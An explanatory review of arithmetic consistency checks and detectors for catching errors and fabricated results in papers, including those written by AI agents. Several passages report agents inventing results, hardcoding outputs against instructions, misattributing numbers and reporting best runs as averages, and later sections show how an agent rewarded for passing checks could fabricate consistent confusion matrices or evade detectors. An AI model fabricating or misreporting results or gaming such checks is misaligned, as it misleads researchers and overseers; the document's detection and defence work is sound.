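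Cross-validation makes the search harder. Researchers with little data often divide it into five or ten parts, called folds. They test the model on each fold after training it on the others, and report the average score. With five folds there are ten unknown counts, and even folds of 20 items allow about 10 billion combinations. The package therefore uses integer linear programming, which either finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions or proves that none exist. This method works only for accuracy, recall, specificity (the share of negatives that the model gets right) and the average of recall and specificity. It cannot test the average F1 over folds, because F1 is not linear in the counts.

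The package also has tests for models that sort items into more than two classes and for models that predict a quantity. When a model predicts a quantity, the mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. A paper that reports a mean squared error of 3.5 and a mean absolute error of 2.0 must therefore contain a mistake, since the square of 2.0 is 4.0.

### Errors in published papers

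The clearest case is the prediction of premature birth from electrical signals in the womb. Several papers reported almost perfect results on a data set with 38 premature births and 262 others. One reported a recall of 91.39%, a specificity of 97.33% and an accuracy of 94.47% from five-fold cross-validation.

Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by the numbers of positives and negatives:

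accuracy = (38 × 91.39 + 262 × 97.33)/300 = 96.6%

This is only approximate for averages over folds, but the reported accuracy is two points lower. Fazekas and Kovács checked all 918 ways of dividing the births among five folds, and none could produce the three scores.

The paper also described adding artificial cases, modelled on the real ones, to raise the number of premature births to 244. With 244 in place of 38, the formula gives 94.47%, exactly as printed. The test set therefore probably included artificial cases as well as real ones. If the artificial cases were added before the data were divided, the model had trained on cases very similar to those it was tested on, which would explain the high scores. Another team had already reached this conclusion by reimplementing the methods of 11 papers, whereas the consistency test needed only three printed scores and the size of the data set.

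In simulations of this mistake, the test detected 71% of cases when the scores had four decimal places, and fewer when they had two or three.

An earlier analysis by the same two researchers covered the 100 most cited papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The retina fills a disc in each photograph, and the black area around it is about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers counted those pixels as correctly classified background and others left them out, usually without saying so. Counting them raises an accuracy of 94% inside the disc to 95.8%. About 30% of the papers had scores that fitted neither way of counting. The rest fitted one of the two, which showed that researchers had been ranking methods by scores that were not comparable.

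The third field was the classification of skin lesions. Seven of the ten most cited papers gave enough detail to test, and 30 of their 139 sets of scores were inconsistent. Twenty of these came from one paper, whose scores all failed. Six more, in three other papers, looked like typing errors. The last four came from a paper whose scores were averaged over both classes in an unusual way, and these inconsistencies disappeared once the checkers allowed for it.

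That paper qualifies Fazekas and Kovács's claim that their test cannot produce false positives, because the checker's assumptions may be uncertain even though the arithmetic is not. The best-explained failures point to poor methods or poor descriptions of them, not to fabrication.

Software engineering has similar problems. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They found 262 inconsistent results (10.7%), spread over 16 papers. Some of these may be false alarms, because their tool, DConfusion, did not allow for averages over folds. They could not check another 715 results because the papers gave too little information. (Elsewhere, their paper puts that number at 823.)

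### Tools that read the whole paper

With packages like mlscorecheck, a person must find the scores and describe the experiment. Newer tools use language models to read the paper. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) checks whether numbers in the text match the tables, percentages add up to 100, sample sizes stay the same and totals match their parts. It uses a language model for these checks, so an error in the model's reading or arithmetic can produce a false positive.

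Skepthical, an automatic reviewer, uses language models to find numerical claims in a paper and Python code to check them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by planting errors in 15 recent machine-learning papers. The 45 numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal in the abstract to percentages that summed to more than 100.

Skepthical found 91% of them, as did GPT-5.5 in a single call without code when it had detailed instructions. With a one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 found 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 4%. The choice of model and instructions therefore mattered more than the code, although code leaves a calculation that others can check. Skepthical raised 99 flags of all kinds on the original papers, and a panel of language models judged about four of them clearly false.

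These results provide little evidence about fabricated papers. Each planted error changed one number in a paper whose other numbers were real, so the paper often still contained the correct value, or a related one, that contradicted the error. Someone who invents a whole table can make all its numbers consistent with each other.

Finding an error may also have little effect on the verdict. In the *PaperAnchor* experiments (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), language models reviewed papers with five wrong numbers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted a wrong number, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. An editor who uses such a tool should read the list of failed checks rather than rely on the overall score.

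### Results with almost no constraint

Loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. It can take practically any positive value, so a single loss, such as 2.31, is almost impossible to test without a related number. For language models, perplexity is usually e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.31 implies a perplexity of about 10.0 or 10.1. Training times and memory use also can't be checked for consistency unless the paper gives totals or ratios.

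When the test set is very large, a granularity check cannot detect an error in an accuracy figure reported alone. With 50,000 items, accuracy changes in steps of 0.002 percentage points, so every percentage with two decimals is possible. Recall and F1 from the same test set can still contradict the accuracy.

The area under the curve (AUC), which Hartgerink used to compare his methods, is hard to test even in small samples because it compares every positive case with every negative one. The 38 premature births and 262 others form 9,956 pairs, enough to make every three-decimal AUC possible. The AUC also does not depend on the model's threshold for classifying a case as positive, so it cannot be recalculated from a confusion matrix, and the tests by Fazekas and Kovács do not cover it.

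Such results are common. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Of the 97 that tested classifiers, 53 reported an AUC, but only 43 reported precision and 38 accuracy. Of the 83 papers that should have shown how much their results varied between runs or folds, only 32 did, so the other 51 have no standard deviations to check.

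## Screening AI-written papers without raw logs

Journal editors usually receive an AI-written paper without the logs of its experiments. They can check the printed numbers against one another, but whether this exposes a false number depends on how it got into the paper. A language model may have made it up while writing the text, a program may have calculated it correctly from simulated data, or it may be a genuine result from a different experiment.

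### Numbers made up in the text

AI agents sometimes invent results when an experiment fails. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers, and a blinded judge found made-up numbers in three runs. In two, the agent did not finish training and reported plausible values instead. In the third, it reported the same accuracy for every configuration. Identical scores might make a reader suspicious, but a broken model that always gives the same answer would also produce them. Invented values that are plausible and vary slightly may pass every consistency test.

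*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) goes too far in concluding that nobody can distinguish real results from fabricated ones by looking at a table. It prints two small tables of sentiment classification results, invites the reader to pick the real one, then reveals that both are invented. But one of those tables probably fails a consistency test.

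Suppose every text in the test set is either positive or negative. Let E be the share of texts that a model gets wrong, and TP the share that it correctly labels positive. Then F1 = 2TP/(2TP + E), which gives

TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share of positive texts in the test set must lie between TP (if the model missed none of them) and TP + E (if all its errors were missed positives). The table applies these bounds to two rows of their second example, allowing for rounding.

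| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Positive texts in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 87.6 | 89.4 | 52% to 65% |
| "Ours" | 91.3 | 87.0 | 29% to 38% |

Both models were supposedly evaluated on the same test set, so the two ranges should overlap. Averaging F1 over the positive and negative classes would not explain the mismatch, because that average can never exceed the accuracy, and the reported F1 in the first row does. The numbers could be possible if the benchmark had three or more classes, but Keita and Homan do not name it. Their other table passes the check, because a test set with 46% to 50% positive texts fits all four rows.

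Most invented results probably contradict nothing else in the paper. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites FabScore, an audit that classified 21.2% of the claims in a set of AI-generated papers as fabricated. Of the fabricated results, 85.9% contradicted the agents' logs, which a reader with only the paper cannot check. AI reviewers had overlooked 86.2% of the fabricated claims, whereas GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in genuine papers.

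### Numbers calculated from simulated data

*PRBench* (2026) asks agents to reproduce physics papers by writing and running the simulations. When their code crashed or ran too slowly, some agents filled the output files with hardcoded values, rough approximations or hand-fitted curves, although the instructions prohibited hardcoded output. In one task, the agent wrote most of a simulation of a quantum system, but its plotting scripts didn't use the simulation and instead drew exponential curves with hardcoded decay constants. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

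The arithmetic in an AI-written paper can be perfect because software did it. A checker might notice that the values on an exponential curve fall by the same factor at every step, but some real physical quantities do this too. PRBench could measure the errors because it had the correct results, which a reviewer of new research doesn't have.

Consistency tests are better at detecting simulated results when the simulation doesn't reproduce how the real measurement works. Suppose a program makes up accuracies for a 250-item test by adding random noise to 87%. Real accuracies on this test are multiples of 0.4%, so a GRIM check would reject about three quarters of the made-up scores if they were reported to one decimal place. Four such scores would all pass only about once in 250 tries. But if the program makes up the number of correct answers and calculates the accuracy from that, every score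 will pass.

Simulated patients can also match a study's summary statistics while getting the relationships between variables wrong. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* gave three language models summary statistics for real hip-fracture patients and had them generate artificial ones. The real patients had a mean age of 85.6 (SD 7.6), and the artificial patients had mean ages of 85.6 or 85.8 (SDs between 7.3 and 7.6). The models did less well on a score for independence in daily life, where the real mean was 15.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's patients averaged 4.9. The correlations and regression results, which the prompts had not supplied, differed substantially from the real ones.

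Means and SDs computed from a file of simulated data would pass GRIM and GRIMMER. If the program drew the treatment and control groups at random from the same population, the groups would also differ by about as much as those in a genuine trial. Correlations are more likely to reveal that the data were simulated, but only if the paper reports them and the checker knows what similar studies found.

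### Real numbers in the wrong place

In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, nine AI agents each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. GPT-6 Astra audited the integrity of all 135 submissions by checking them against the agents' files, and only 21 passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agents had invented their numbers or misreported real ones.

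The judge's records suggested incorrect reporting. The description of the method did not match the code in 52% of the checks for that problem, while only 1% of the checks for hardcoded values failed. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeated runs when the agent had completed nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that were not results.

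| Status of the number | Count |
|---|---|
| Supported by the right result | 158 |
| In the agent's files, but for a different result | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed. The sample overrepresented numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated the share at 81%. The six missing numbers were not necessarily fabricated, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from an earlier paper.

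Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's score. Another presented a standard deviation from a different run as the error of its model. A third reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds.

Real scores that a paper mislabels usually pass internal checks because an actual measurement produced them. Suppose a baseline gets 218 of 250 questions right and the proposed method gets 214. If the agent reports the baseline's 87.2% for its own method, that score is still possible on a 250-question test. If it also copies the baseline's precision, recall and F1, those will be consistent with one another. A single run's score reported as the average of three will also pass, since all three runs could have had that score.

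A consistency check may work if the agent copies only part of a result. An F1 score copied without its precision and recall will probably be inconsistent with the precision and recall reported beside it. A score copied from a different test set may have the wrong granularity, so 87.3% from a 1,000-item test would be impossible on a 250-item test. But many of the numbers in this benchmark were error values, fidelities and other physical quantities that can take almost any value.

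The labels come from two members of the research team and cover one benchmark, so the split may differ elsewhere. The count of 21 passes also depends on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 re-graded 30 submissions, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers by comparing the words around them with labels in the agent's files, but it cannot work without those files.

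### A detector trained on invented tables

In *TAB-AUDIT*, published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues used examples to train a program to recognise invented tables, rather than looking for contradictions. They collected 1,215 papers by people and had language models fabricate another 1,173, all about experiments in natural language processing.

For 976 of the fabricated papers, the researchers gave GPT-4o the abstracts of related papers and asked it to find a research gap, propose an idea and write a complete paper with results tables. Nobody ran the experiments. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which the researchers held out to test the detector on a newer model's writing. Three doctoral students who judged 25 tables of each kind by eye did only moderately well, with an AUROC of .66.

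The detector's central feature rests on the idea that a language model can imitate the wording of a results table more easily than its numbers. Another language model, such as GPT-2, reads two versions of each table. One keeps the titles, headings and row labels but hides the numbers. The other keeps only the numbers, split into digits, so that 98.7 becomes "9 8 . 7". The program calculates the perplexity of each version, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. The mismatch score is

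mismatch = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|), where d = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the wording

For example, perplexities of 60 for the digits and 20 for the wording give a d of 40 and a score of 3.7. A high score means the headings look ordinary but the numbers do not.

The program adds features for each table's layout, such as the number of rows and columns, and for patterns in its numbers. It takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables and feeds the medians to a classifier. The table shows how well different features separated GPT-4o's papers from human-written ones, with GPT-2 calculating the perplexities.

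| Features | AUROC | Fabricated papers flagged | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score only | .637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Number patterns only | .950 | 70.3% | 5.4% |
| Layout only | .963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All features, with the best classifier | .987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |

The mismatch score, which Huang and colleagues call their key feature, performs worst when used alone. Using other observer models raises its AUROC to at most .794. Table layout is far more informative, but it has no direct connection with whether anyone ran an experiment.

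Every fabricated paper in the collection was written by AI and every genuine one by people, so the detector may have learned to recognise how AI lays out a table rather than fabricated results. This is a serious problem for screening AI-written papers, because an agent that runs real experiments may format its tables the same way. The 5.4% false positive rate applies to human-written papers, and the rate for genuine AI-written papers is unknown.

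The number patterns are closer to evidence of invented data. GPT-4o's tables were too regular, with more repeated values and more columns that steadily rose or fell.

| Average per table | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers equal to the most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Share of columns that only rise or only fall | 19% | 42% |
| Decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Some of this regularity could come from smaller tables. Three different values in random order steadily rise or fall one time in three, but four do so one time in twelve. Researchers also often sort their results from worst to best. Individual tables varied so much that a neat column by itself is very weak evidence.

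The detector flagged only 21.8% of the GPT-5.2 papers and, again, 5.4% of the human papers. Its AUROC was .883, so it often ranked a GPT-5.2 paper as more suspicious than a human one, but most GPT-5.2 papers scored below the threshold for flagging. The researchers had set that threshold using only 51 human papers, so the scores of two or three papers largely determined it.

Lowering the threshold would catch more fabricated papers but also flag more genuine ones. In a separate comparison, a version trained on GPT-4o's papers with Llama as the observer caught 89.8% of GPT-5.2's papers, at a false positive rate of 14.9%. Another version, trained on Qwen2.5's papers with Qwen as the observer, caught all of GPT-4o's papers but only 14.7% of GPT-5.2's, and flagged 10.6% of human papers. The detector therefore learns patterns specific to particular generators, and its performance on one model's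 papers poorly predicts its performance on another's.

The program also does not test arithmetic. One feature measures how often a number in a row is the difference between two others, but the program never checks whether an F1 score is consistent with its precision and recall or whether an accuracy is possible. A table could therefore pass with impossible values if it had the right layout, or fail even if it had no errors.

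Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from two years of a leading conference on language processing. It flagged 17, or 1.2%. A false positive rate of 5.4% would have produced about 79 flags even if every paper was genuine, so the rate must be lower for these papers, and an error rate measured on one collection may not hold for another. The researchers rightly treat the 17 flags as a reason for manual review and not as evidence of misconduct.

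### What a flag is worth

Suppose an editor uses the detector on 1,000 papers, of which 100 are fabricated. At the rates for GPT-5.2, it flags about 22 of the fabricated papers and 49 of the 900 genuine ones. Only 31% of the flagged papers are fabricated, and 78 fabricated papers pass. Fabricated papers make up 8.4% of the unflagged ones, not much less than the original 10%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of fabricated papers.

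| Fabricated papers among 1,000 | GPT-4o rates: true and false flags | Correct flags | GPT-5.2 rates: true and false flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 and 53 | 26% | 4 and 53 | 8% |
| 100 | 93 and 49 | 66% | 22 and 49 | 31% |
| 500 | 467 and 27 | 95% | 109 and 27 | 80% |

Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate is a quick way to calculate how much a flag raises the odds of fabrication. For GPT-5.2 this gives 21.8/5.4, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 4. With 100 fabricated papers and 900 genuine ones, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 4:9.

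These figures are uncertain. The detector wrongly flagged 11 of 203 human papers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 9%, so the editor could get between 27 and 85 false flags. No one knows what share of AI-written papers are fabricated, either. The 114 failures in *Into the Unknown* can't be used to estimate this share, because most of the unsupported numbers examined there were real.

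Running more tests catches more fabricated papers, but it also quickly raises the chance of flagging a genuine one. If each of k independent tests has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that a genuine paper fails at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false flag | Genuine papers flagged out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45 |
| 5 | 23% | 204 |
| 10 | 40% | 361 |
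| 20 | 64% | 577 |

With 20 tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, requiring two failures would still flag 26% of genuine papers. The Bonferroni correction would limit each test to a false positive rate of 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate just below 5%, but each test would then miss more fabrication. Real tests are rarely independent. When two tests react to the same odd table, a paper will often fail both. Fewer genuine papers therefore fail at least one test than if the tests were independent, but a paper that fails two may have only one problem.

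Checks for impossible values do not have a built-in error rate like this. A correctly reported accuracy on 250 items will pass no matter how many other scores are tested. But genuine papers also contain mistakes. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) found that human reviewers had pointed out an inconsistency between text, figures, tables or equations in 17.0% of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. If 17% of both genuine and fabricated papers had such an inconsistency, flagging them all would catch 17 of the 100 fabricated papers and 153 of the 900 genuine ones. Fabricated papers would make up 10% of the flagged papers, the same share as in the whole pile.

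### Reading the numbers correctly

Screening thousands of papers also requires a program that can find the reported numbers and identify what each one describes. A misread number can make a consistent result look impossible. If a program misreads 1% of the numbers in a way that triggers a flag, a paper with 50 numbers has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

Pleunes tested language models on this task with two scripts, one for statcheck's p-value test and one for GRIM. In each script, the model extracts the numbers and Python code does the arithmetic. For the p-value test, GPT-4o-mini read each of 40 psychology articles three times in 500-word segments, and Pleunes used the most frequent output.

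The script found 805 of the 818 results that Pleunes judged it should have found, or 98.4%. Statcheck found 61.2% in its own validity study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Pleunes excluded eight articles because their tables were missing from the web versions, so his figure applies mainly to results in running text.

The p-value script raised 64 flags, of which 53 were correct, and missed one inconsistency. Seven of the 11 false flags concerned p-values printed as .000, which a stricter definition counts as errors. In three others, the model confused "<" with ">", and in the last it mistook a one-tailed test for a two-tailed one. The screening costs about two cents per article and is accurate enough for a first pass if someone checks the flags.

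GRIM was much harder to automate. A t statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value usually appear together, while a mean may be in a table and its group size several paragraphs earlier. The model must also recognise whether the data were whole numbers. Pleunes used the larger GPT-4o for this script, ran the script on 40 articles from Brown and Heathers' study, and compared its flags with their notes.

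| Articles | Means flagged by the script | Means marked by Brown and Heathers | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with marked inconsistencies | 46 | 61 | 20 |
| 16 testable, but with none marked | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 with no testable means | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Only 20 of the script's 117 flags (17%) matched one of the 61 means marked in the notes, and the script missed the other 41. More than half of the missed means were in tables. In seven cases the script used the wrong group size, and in four the paper gave a percentage, which the script could not handle. It also treated every scale as a single question. Brown warned that the notes probably contained omissions and a few false positives, but these cannot account for such a large gap.

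Both models are now old, and current ones probably match means with group sizes more reliably, but omissions are still common. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested language models on extracting data for meta-analyses. The extracted values were mostly correct, but every model left out key information. Prompts tailored to the task worked best, raising the share of information found by up to 15%. A screening tool can't check numbers it fails to extract, so any clean result should include how many numbers it tested.

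An editor could skip the extraction and ask a model to find mistakes. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested this with 713 errors that language models had inserted into peer-reviewed papers, each serious enough to undermine a key claim. The best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of them when it could name up to ten suspect passages per paper. Not all of the errors were numerical, so this figure does not directly measure how well models check tables. An editor would also still have a lot to read, with up to ten passages to check in each paper.

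### Reporting rules that make papers easier to check

Many papers can't be tested because they leave out information that would fit on one line. Crone, for example, had to guess the group sizes in his study of retracted papers. Journals could require papers to report the sample size, after exclusions, for every mean and percentage. In machine learning, this means the number of test items each model completed and the number of runs. Papers should also state how many questions make up each score, because GRIM needs that number too.

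An extra decimal place can make a large sample testable. With 150 people answering one question each, GRIM cannot reject any mean printed to two decimals, but it rejects 85% of random means printed to three. The extra digits may suggest more precision than the study has, so authors can put them in a supplementary table instead of the main text.

For classifiers, the most useful addition is the full confusion matrix. A checker can calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1 exactly from its counts. The counts also let a checker compare rows of a results table, because the number of actual positives must be the same for every model tested on the same items. With confusion matrices, anyone could have seen that Keita and Homan's DeBERTa row and "Ours" row came from different test sets. The same check would catch many results that an agent had copied from an experiment on other data.

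Printing the score from each run would also help readers catch an agent that reports its best run as the average. If the runs scored 86.8%, 87.2% and 88.4%, the average is about 87.5%, so a reported average of 88.4% contradicts the table. The paper should say whether "±" means a standard deviation or a standard error.

Journals could ask for all of these numbers in a simple data file as well as in the paper. A screening program could then read the file instead of reconstructing tables from a PDF, the step that caused most of the misses in Pleunes's GRIM trial. The file would contain only summary statistics, so authors could supply it even when they cannot share patients' records or a private data set.

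Keita and Homan cite a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences in which the average paper documented only 20% to 30% of the details needed to reproduce it. They also point out that authors fill in conference checklists themselves, so someone who invented the results can tick every box. They propose a signed record, created while the experiment runs, that authors cannot alter afterwards.

Better reporting would mostly help catch careless mistakes and numbers made up one at a time. A program that invents a confusion matrix and then calculates every score from it will satisfy all of these rules, and an agent could learn to do this if passing the checks earned it a reward.

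## What happens when an agent is rewarded for passing the tests

Developers often train AI agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Consistency tests would be convenient for scoring research papers because they are automatic and take little compute. A developer who wanted an agent to report its results carefully could give it one point for every paper in which no number fails a test.

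### Several ways to earn the point

Suppose three agents must each test a classifier on 250 items. The first runs the experiment, gets 218 right answers and reports an accuracy of 87.2%. The second skips the experiment, makes up a confusion matrix with 228 right answers, and reports an accuracy of 91.2%, along with the precision, recall and F1 that follow from the matrix. The third reports only a loss of 2.31 and writes that the classifier performed well. None of the three papers contains an inconsistency, so each agent earns the reward.

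The developer wanted the first agent's behaviour, but the reward does not favour it over that of the other two, and may even favour theirs. A real experiment takes time and can crash before producing anything to report, and an agent copying many true numbers will sometimes copy one wrongly.

The reward would still do some good by penalising typing errors and half-copied results, so an agent that already ran its experiments honestly would learn to report them more accurately. But it would also reward an agent that ran its experiment many times and reported only the best run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did this. The numbers they reported were all real, but they mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all.

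Reward hacking is getting a high score on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faked experiment outputs among the reward-hacking risks of training research agents, and recommends checking the reported numbers against the execution logs.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent to pass GRIM or statcheck. The closest comparison is a study of invented references, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, in which Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of open language models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. The post-trained models fabricated citations far more often than the base models (56.7% against 4.8%). Asking for sources sharply raised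 the rate in the post-trained models but not in the original base models.

Naboulsi then built an automatic judge that checked only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time, because they cited more. A reward for consistent numbers has the same weakness, because it also depends only on what is on the page. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the study cannot show that rewards caused the fabrication. The models may have been following the instruction to provide sources. The study's main prediction, that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, also failed.

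*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, found no significant reward hacking in two case studies. The agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate its results. Two papers are too few to show how often agents behave this well, or whether they would still do so after long training on a flawed reward.

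### Why arithmetic cannot help

Statistics calculated correctly from simulated ratings pass GRIM and GRIMMER, because the simulated file is itself a data set that could produce them. For the same reason, they will pass any other arithmetic test, including those not yet invented, and reporting more decimals makes no difference. The simulated data only have to match the paper's description, with the stated number of people and whole-number answers within the scale.

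Tests for impossible values therefore cannot detect reports of this kind. This is consistent with Crone's finding that retracted psychology papers had, if anything, fewer statcheck errors than other papers.

### The limit for all other tests

Tests for implausible values can catch simulated data, but only to the extent that fabricated reports differ from genuine ones. Total variation distance measures that difference. Let G(x) be the share of genuine reports that look like x, and F(x) the share of fabricated reports that do. The distance is

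TV = ½ × Σ |F(x) − G(x)|

where the sum covers every possible report. It is 0 if the two kinds of report are equally likely to look any given way, and 1 if no report could belong to both kinds.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this distance to set a limit on detectors of AI-written text. The same limit applies to any two sources, including genuine and fabricated reports:

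sensitivity − false positive rate ≤ TV

To see why, suppose reports of clinical trials differ only in how similar their groups are before treatment. The shares in the table are invented.

| Groups before treatment | Genuine reports | Fabricated reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| Very similar | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Ordinary | 60% | 35% | −25 |
| Very different | 20% | 5% | −15 |

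Ignoring the signs, the differences add up to 80 points, so the distance is 40%.

A test amounts to a list of rows to flag. Each row on the list adds its fabricated share to the sensitivity and its genuine share to the false positive rate, so it changes the gap between the two rates by the number in the last column. The gap is largest when the list contains only the rows with a plus sign. Flagging the first two rows gives a sensitivity of 60%, a false positive rate of 20% and a gap of 40 points, which equals the distance. Adding the third row would reduce the gap to 15 points.

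An editor who can accept a false positive rate of at most 5% can flag only the first row, which catches 30% of the fabricated reports. The formula's upper limit is 45%, but a test can reach it only at certain thresholds.

The limit also applies to any combination of tests and any trained detector that uses the same information. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that a cruder score can lose some of the separation between two sources but cannot create any. A better detector can therefore get closer to the limit but not exceed it.

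Suppose the fabricators learn to make their groups less alike, and the four fabricated shares become 10%, 20%, 55% and 15%. The distance falls to 10%. The old rule now catches 30% of fabricated reports and still flags 20% of genuine ones. If half of all reports were fabricated, the best possible test would misjudge 45% of reports, up from 30%.

The distance also determines whether an agent earns more reward by being honest. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for an accepted paper and none for a flagged one, and loses 0.2 points more by running the real experiment than by inventing the results.

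| | Honest agent | Fabricating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fabricators adapt | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Afterwards | 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

An agent does better by being honest only if the test's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate by more than the effort that fabrication saves. That gap can't be larger than the statistical distance between honest and fabricated papers, so when the distance is smaller than the effort saved, no test of the paper alone can make honesty the better choice.

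Evidence from several papers can widen the gap again, since Chakraborty and colleagues show that it grows with the number of independent samples from the same source. After the fabricators adapt, 30% of fabricated papers and 20% of genuine ones fail the rule in the example. Flagging any agent with at least five failures in 20 papers would catch about 76% of the agents that always fabricate, but would also flag about 37% of the honest ones. With 100 papers and a threshold of 25 failures, the figures are about 89% and 13%. Few human researchers write 100 papers on similar experiments, but an agent easily could. The method is much weaker against an agent that fabricates only one paper in ten, since 21% of its papers would fail, compared with 20% for an honest agent.

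Nobody knows how much genuine and fabricated reports really differ, and the difference changes as models change. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o was given descriptive statistics from a real database of surgical patients and produced data that aligned closely with it. Detectors can also become less effective without anyone trying to evade them, as when Huang and colleagues' detector missed most of the papers generated by a newer model.

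### The eye-surgery data sets

The most direct evidence on adaptation comes from Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, Italian eye specialists who had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial in 2023. The trial compared two kinds of cornea transplant, and the fake patients did better with one of them. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Giannaccare said they wanted to show that a model could produce convincing results within minutes, even ones that contradicted the evidence.

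*Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson, who later led the work on INSPECT-SR, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data, and their thorough check found inconsistencies. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* reports seven flaws that Wjst found with only a quick script. No values were missing, some patients' names didn't match their sex, and surgeons had apparently performed planned operations at weekends. Too many patients were exactly 17 years old, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed.

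Wjst then joined the Italian group for a second study. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a forger learns from such an examination. They had GPT-4o create 12 data sets for three fictional studies of eye treatments in November 2024. They ran 304 checks on these, covering patients' details, last digits, correlations, outliers and the shapes of distributions. They then used the findings to write detailed instructions for a customised version of the model, had it create 12 new data sets and repeated the checks.

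| | First 12 data sets | 12 revised data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 304 | 304 |
| Marks of fabrication | 103 (33.9%) | 14 (4.6%) |

The study describes this as 29.3% fewer signs of fabrication, but 29.3 is the drop in percentage points. The number of signs fell by 86%. Four of the 12 revised sets passed as authentic, and the other eight still had suspiciously shaped distributions or other problems.

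The first 12 datasets contained 12 mismatches between names and gender, 12 baseline visits at weekends, nine age calculation errors and 12 very weak correlations between variables. Readers of a published paper couldn't see most of these, because papers don't print patients' names or visit dates. The examiners had the raw data, so they had an easier task than an editor who sees only summary statistics.

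In other ways the study may understate the problem. People read the results and revised the instructions only once, while an automated system could repeat that loop thousands of times. But no model was trained, so the study does not show that a reward would lead an agent to the same result. Taloni and colleagues also used the same kinds of checks before and after the revision, and a new kind might have caught the four sets that passed. All 608 checks were on fake data, so they give no false positive rate, and genuine clinical records might well fail some of them too.

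Research on lie detectors suggests that rewarding an agent for passing consistency tests could either make it honest or teach it to evade them. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that both outcomes were possible when models were trained with a lie detector, depending partly on how many lies it caught. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also got the best results with a highly sensitive detector. Consistency tests miss most well-simulated data, so they are a poor choice for training.

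### Keeping some tests out of training

A developer can reward an agent for passing some tests and keep others to check it afterwards. If the agent does much better on the rewarded tests than on the others, it has probably adapted to those tests instead of becoming more reliable.

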